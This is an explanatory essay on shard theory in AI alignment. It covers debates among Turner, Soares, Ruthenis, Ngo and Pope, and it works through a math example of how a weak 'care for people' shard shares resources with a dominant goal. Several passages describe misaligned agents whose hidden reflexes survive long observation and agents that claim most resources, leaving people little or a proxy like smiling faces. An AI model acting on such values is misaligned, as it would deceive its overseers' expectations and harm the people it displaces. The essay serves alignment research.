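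Turner's main reply is that an agent whose decisions depend mostly on diamonds wouldn't adopt a utility function that led to no diamonds, since it could foresee that result. He accepts that reflection can eliminate some shards, such as a shard for mockery, which other shards have a reason to remove because it directly opposes kindness. But a shard for making staples would compete with the diamond shard only for materials and energy, and the two could trade. For example, one kind of comet might be better for making staples and another for making diamonds. Turner still called Soares's objection a "live and legit worry".

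In the comments on *Niceness is unnatural*, a reviewer of the shard theory essays similarly argued that an agent that already valued altruism, and endorsed valuing it, would try to avoid any damage to its altruism that it could foresee. The reviewer agreed that a value is more vulnerable before the agent endorses it. Another commenter asked what standard the agent would use to choose among several consistent sets of values, and pointed out that if reflection changes the agent's final values, it must be doing more than removing inefficient ways of pursuing them.

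The reply works best for an agent with one dominant shard. Turner's trainers produce such an agent by putting a diamond at the end of every task. An accidentally misaligned agent has not been trained with one chosen thing accompanying every reward, so its shards may be closer in strength. The outcome would then depend more on how the agent settles conflicts between them, as Soares argues.

Soares's last objection is that Turner addressed the wrong problem. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, had asked how to build an AI that definitely maximizes one simple thing, because solving that problem would show them how to aim any mind at a target. Turner said he hadn't claimed to solve it, and that an AI devoted purely to diamonds would be extremely hard to build. Soares also predicted that an agent optimizing for its mixture of learned goals would fill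 the universe with something other than diamonds. Turner asked why the agent would choose that outcome if a strong diamond shard influenced its decisions.

### Which shards would take part?

According to Chan, one of shard theory's claims is that shards able to plan will outcompete reflexes. For example, a shard for staying healthy can steer someone away from a sweet shop, so the shard for sweets is never active there. Reward then keeps strengthening the health shard but not the sweets shard, which gradually loses influence. Chan adds that training methods that remove unneeded computations would probably speed this up.

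However, policy-gradient updates don't change unused weights, so a reflex that the agent avoids triggering may keep its full strength unless something else weakens it. Developers who had watched an agent behave consistently for a year might conclude that it had lost the reflex, even though one unusual situation would trigger it again.

One commenter on Soares's reply to the diamond plan thought that very few shards would survive reflection. On this view, the final goal would mostly be an extrapolation of the one or few shards most closely connected to the reasoning the agent uses to reflect. Shards for doing science or seeking power would have an advantage because planning already involves them. The agent would treat most other shards the way a person treats an urge to eat ice cream on sight, as something to plan around rather than a moral principle. The commenter expected many of the safety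 properties developers hope for to be urges of this kind.

If this is right, a misaligned agent's final values would be narrower than its training suggests and harder to recognize by watching it work. But another commenter argued that reflection is a context like any other. Trainers could have the agent think about its values and reward it when it concluded that it wanted more diamonds. Diamonds would then matter to it during reflection as well as in mazes. The commenter left open to what extent training in mazes alone would have that effect.

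Turner allowed that the final utility function might have fewer terms because the handshake includes only the shards that are active when it takes place. In the diamond story, the shard for human approval is weak and mainly active near people in situations like early training. An agent that settled its values while running alone on a server farm might therefore leave that shard out.

### Ruthenis's planner

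Thane Ruthenis, who also writes on the Alignment Forum, tried to reconcile shards with a utility function. He thought shard theory explained why human values are so messy, but not how people can change their behavior so quickly. For example, an argument for utilitarianism can lead someone to stop donating to local causes after decades of doing so. People under a totalitarian government can also convincingly act out values they don't hold.

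Ruthenis therefore adds a planner whose goal is to satisfy the weighted preferences of all the shards. It might be a separate mechanism, a group of advanced shards that specialize in planning, or an arrangement among the shards. People sometimes act on autopilot, but when the planner controls behavior, it has to turn habits and reactions into goals it can plan for. Someone who fears spiders might interpret the fear as a value, "I dislike spiders", or as an unwanted reaction to get rid of. Someone raised with strict moral rules might keep them, or decide that their purpose was to make people happy and become a utilitarian.

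This explains how one agent can have both a single overall aim and a thousand separate desires. But the result depends on how the planner interprets each shard. The warehouse robot's tendency to avoid orange vests could become a concern for people, a dislike of orange, or a fault that the robot deletes. Only a concern for people would protect the nurses in blue. Ruthenis asks how many sets of values this process could produce and what would limit the possibilities, but he leaves both questions open. His account therefore makes it plausible that a capable agent would have a unified goal, but doesn't make that goal much easier to predict.

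### Ngo's complaint and Turner's answer

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, complained that shard theorists focused on rejecting the rational maximizer and neglected to explain how rational agents arise from shards, which he considered the most interesting question about them. In his view, simple heuristics combine into larger structures that become more goal-directed at each level. For instance, ordinary concern for other people's welfare can grow into a utilitarian outlook that governs everything a person does. Pope and Turner had estimated that most shards are optimizers only in the sense that a thermostat is one. Even if they were right about most shards, they could have overlooked the few that come to matter most.

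Another reader described the problem as a central gap in the theory, which doesn't clearly explain how shards that start out as simple reflexes later come to negotiate like rational agents. The reader wrote that researchers already had this problem with whole agents, and that shard theory had reproduced it inside the agent.

Turner told Ngo that he wasn't ignoring the question and had once written about it in some detail. He said he had burned out before getting past introductory material. He felt that he wasn't getting his intuitions across, and that people who didn't seem to understand the ideas were claiming to have known them already. Theoretical progress also began to seem less important to him because he "hadn't even empirically confirmed" his basic suspicion that real systems develop several situational shards. He later found evidence for this in the maze-solving network.

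So when Turner wrote the diamond story, he had no experimental confirmation of its starting point, let alone its ending. He agreed with the other reader that a substantial gap remained, and said he was trying to write out in rough code how an agent made of shards might plan and reflect.

### Would full agreement cost too much?

Pope once expected shards to make every trade that would benefit them. On AXRP, he said he had changed his mind because working out all the trades would take too much computation. To give each shard the right weight, the agent would have to predict which situations it will face and how strongly each shard will respond in them. If situations differed in only 40 yes-or-no features, there would be more than a trillion possible situations. An agent that predicted its future situations wrongly would give its shards the wrong weights.

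This is a good argument against expecting complete consistency, but an agent could still make the few trades that matter most without settling every smaller conflict. The diamond agent needs only one rule, "acquire first, look later", to remove the conflict over the 100 extra diamonds. The conflicts that cause the largest losses are also the ones an agent is most likely to notice.

Pope also replied that any utility function this process produced would be extremely complicated. It would have to rank every possible future of the universe to match the behavior of something as complex as a brain, and he saw no reason for it to reduce to a simple quantity such as the number of gold coins. He warned against assuming that a network's goal is to maximize its internal scores. People's brains produce something like a score for how well life is going, he said, but people don't want surgery that would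 convince them everything was fine.

But complexity alone wouldn't protect people. An agent whose utility function has a thousand terms might still devote nearly all its resources to one of them.

### What would a weak shard get?

Suppose a misaligned agent has two shards, one for delivering parcels with a weight of 0.9 and one for caring about people with a weight of 0.1. They have to divide a resource, such as land, that each could use for its own purposes. Let $x$ be the parcel shard's share. If each shard's value grows with the logarithm of its share, the agent chooses $x$ to maximize

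$$0.9\ln x+0.1\ln(1-x)$$

At the best division, moving a little land from one shard to the other makes no difference to the total, so

$$\frac{0.9}{x}=\frac{0.1}{1-x}\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=0.9$$

The parcel shard gets 90% of the land and the people shard gets 10%. Because their values are logarithmic, each extra piece of land is worth less to a shard than the one before. Once the parcel shard has 90%, the next piece would be worth more to the people shard.

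With linear values, every piece of land is worth as much as the last, and the agent maximizes

$$0.9x+0.1(1-x)=0.1+0.8x$$

This keeps rising until $x=1$, so the parcel shard takes everything. The people shard has the same weight as before but gets nothing.

The two shards might also have differently shaped values, in which case the people shard's share depends on the total amount of land. The table shows this share for 1 and 100 units of land.

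| Parcel shard's values | People shard's values | Share for people, 1 unit | Share for people, 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 10% | 10% |
| Linear | Linear | 0% | 0% |
| Linear | Logarithmic | 11% | 0.11% |
| Logarithmic | Linear | 0% | 91% |

In the third row, the people shard gets about 0.11 units however much land there is, and the parcel shard gets the rest. In the last row, the parcel shard's demand stops at 9 units, so almost all the additional land goes to people. Whether a shard's demand has a limit can therefore matter more than the shard's weight, and shard theory leaves open whether it does.

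The result also depends on how the shards bargain. These calculations add up the weighted values. If the shards instead multiplied their values, with the weights as exponents, they would maximize $x^{0.9}(1-x)^{0.1}$, and even shards with linear values would split the land 90 to 10. Turner doesn't specify in his story which rule the handshake would follow.

A weak shard can also do better if some resources suit it particularly well, as in Turner's example of the comets. If the weighted values are linear and add up, the people shard gets any item that is more than nine times as useful to it as to the parcel shard. The Earth might be such an item, since people already live there and boxes could be stacked elsewhere.

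This bears on a long dispute between Soares and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano argued that an AI would quite plausibly be at least somewhat nice to people, as people are to animals. The question still seemed unresolved when a LessWrong discussion asked, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* The example supports Christiano's view to the extent that an agent's stronger values have diminishing returns or the agent can spare the Earth while giving up little. It supports Soares's view if the stronger values always have a use for more resources, or if the weak shard has no part in the bargain.

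Even a guaranteed 10% share goes to whatever the shard values, which may not be what people would want for themselves. If the agent's concern for people formed around smiling faces in front of its camera, it might use that share to keep a few people in view and smiling, while the parcel shard built warehouses on everyone else's farmland.
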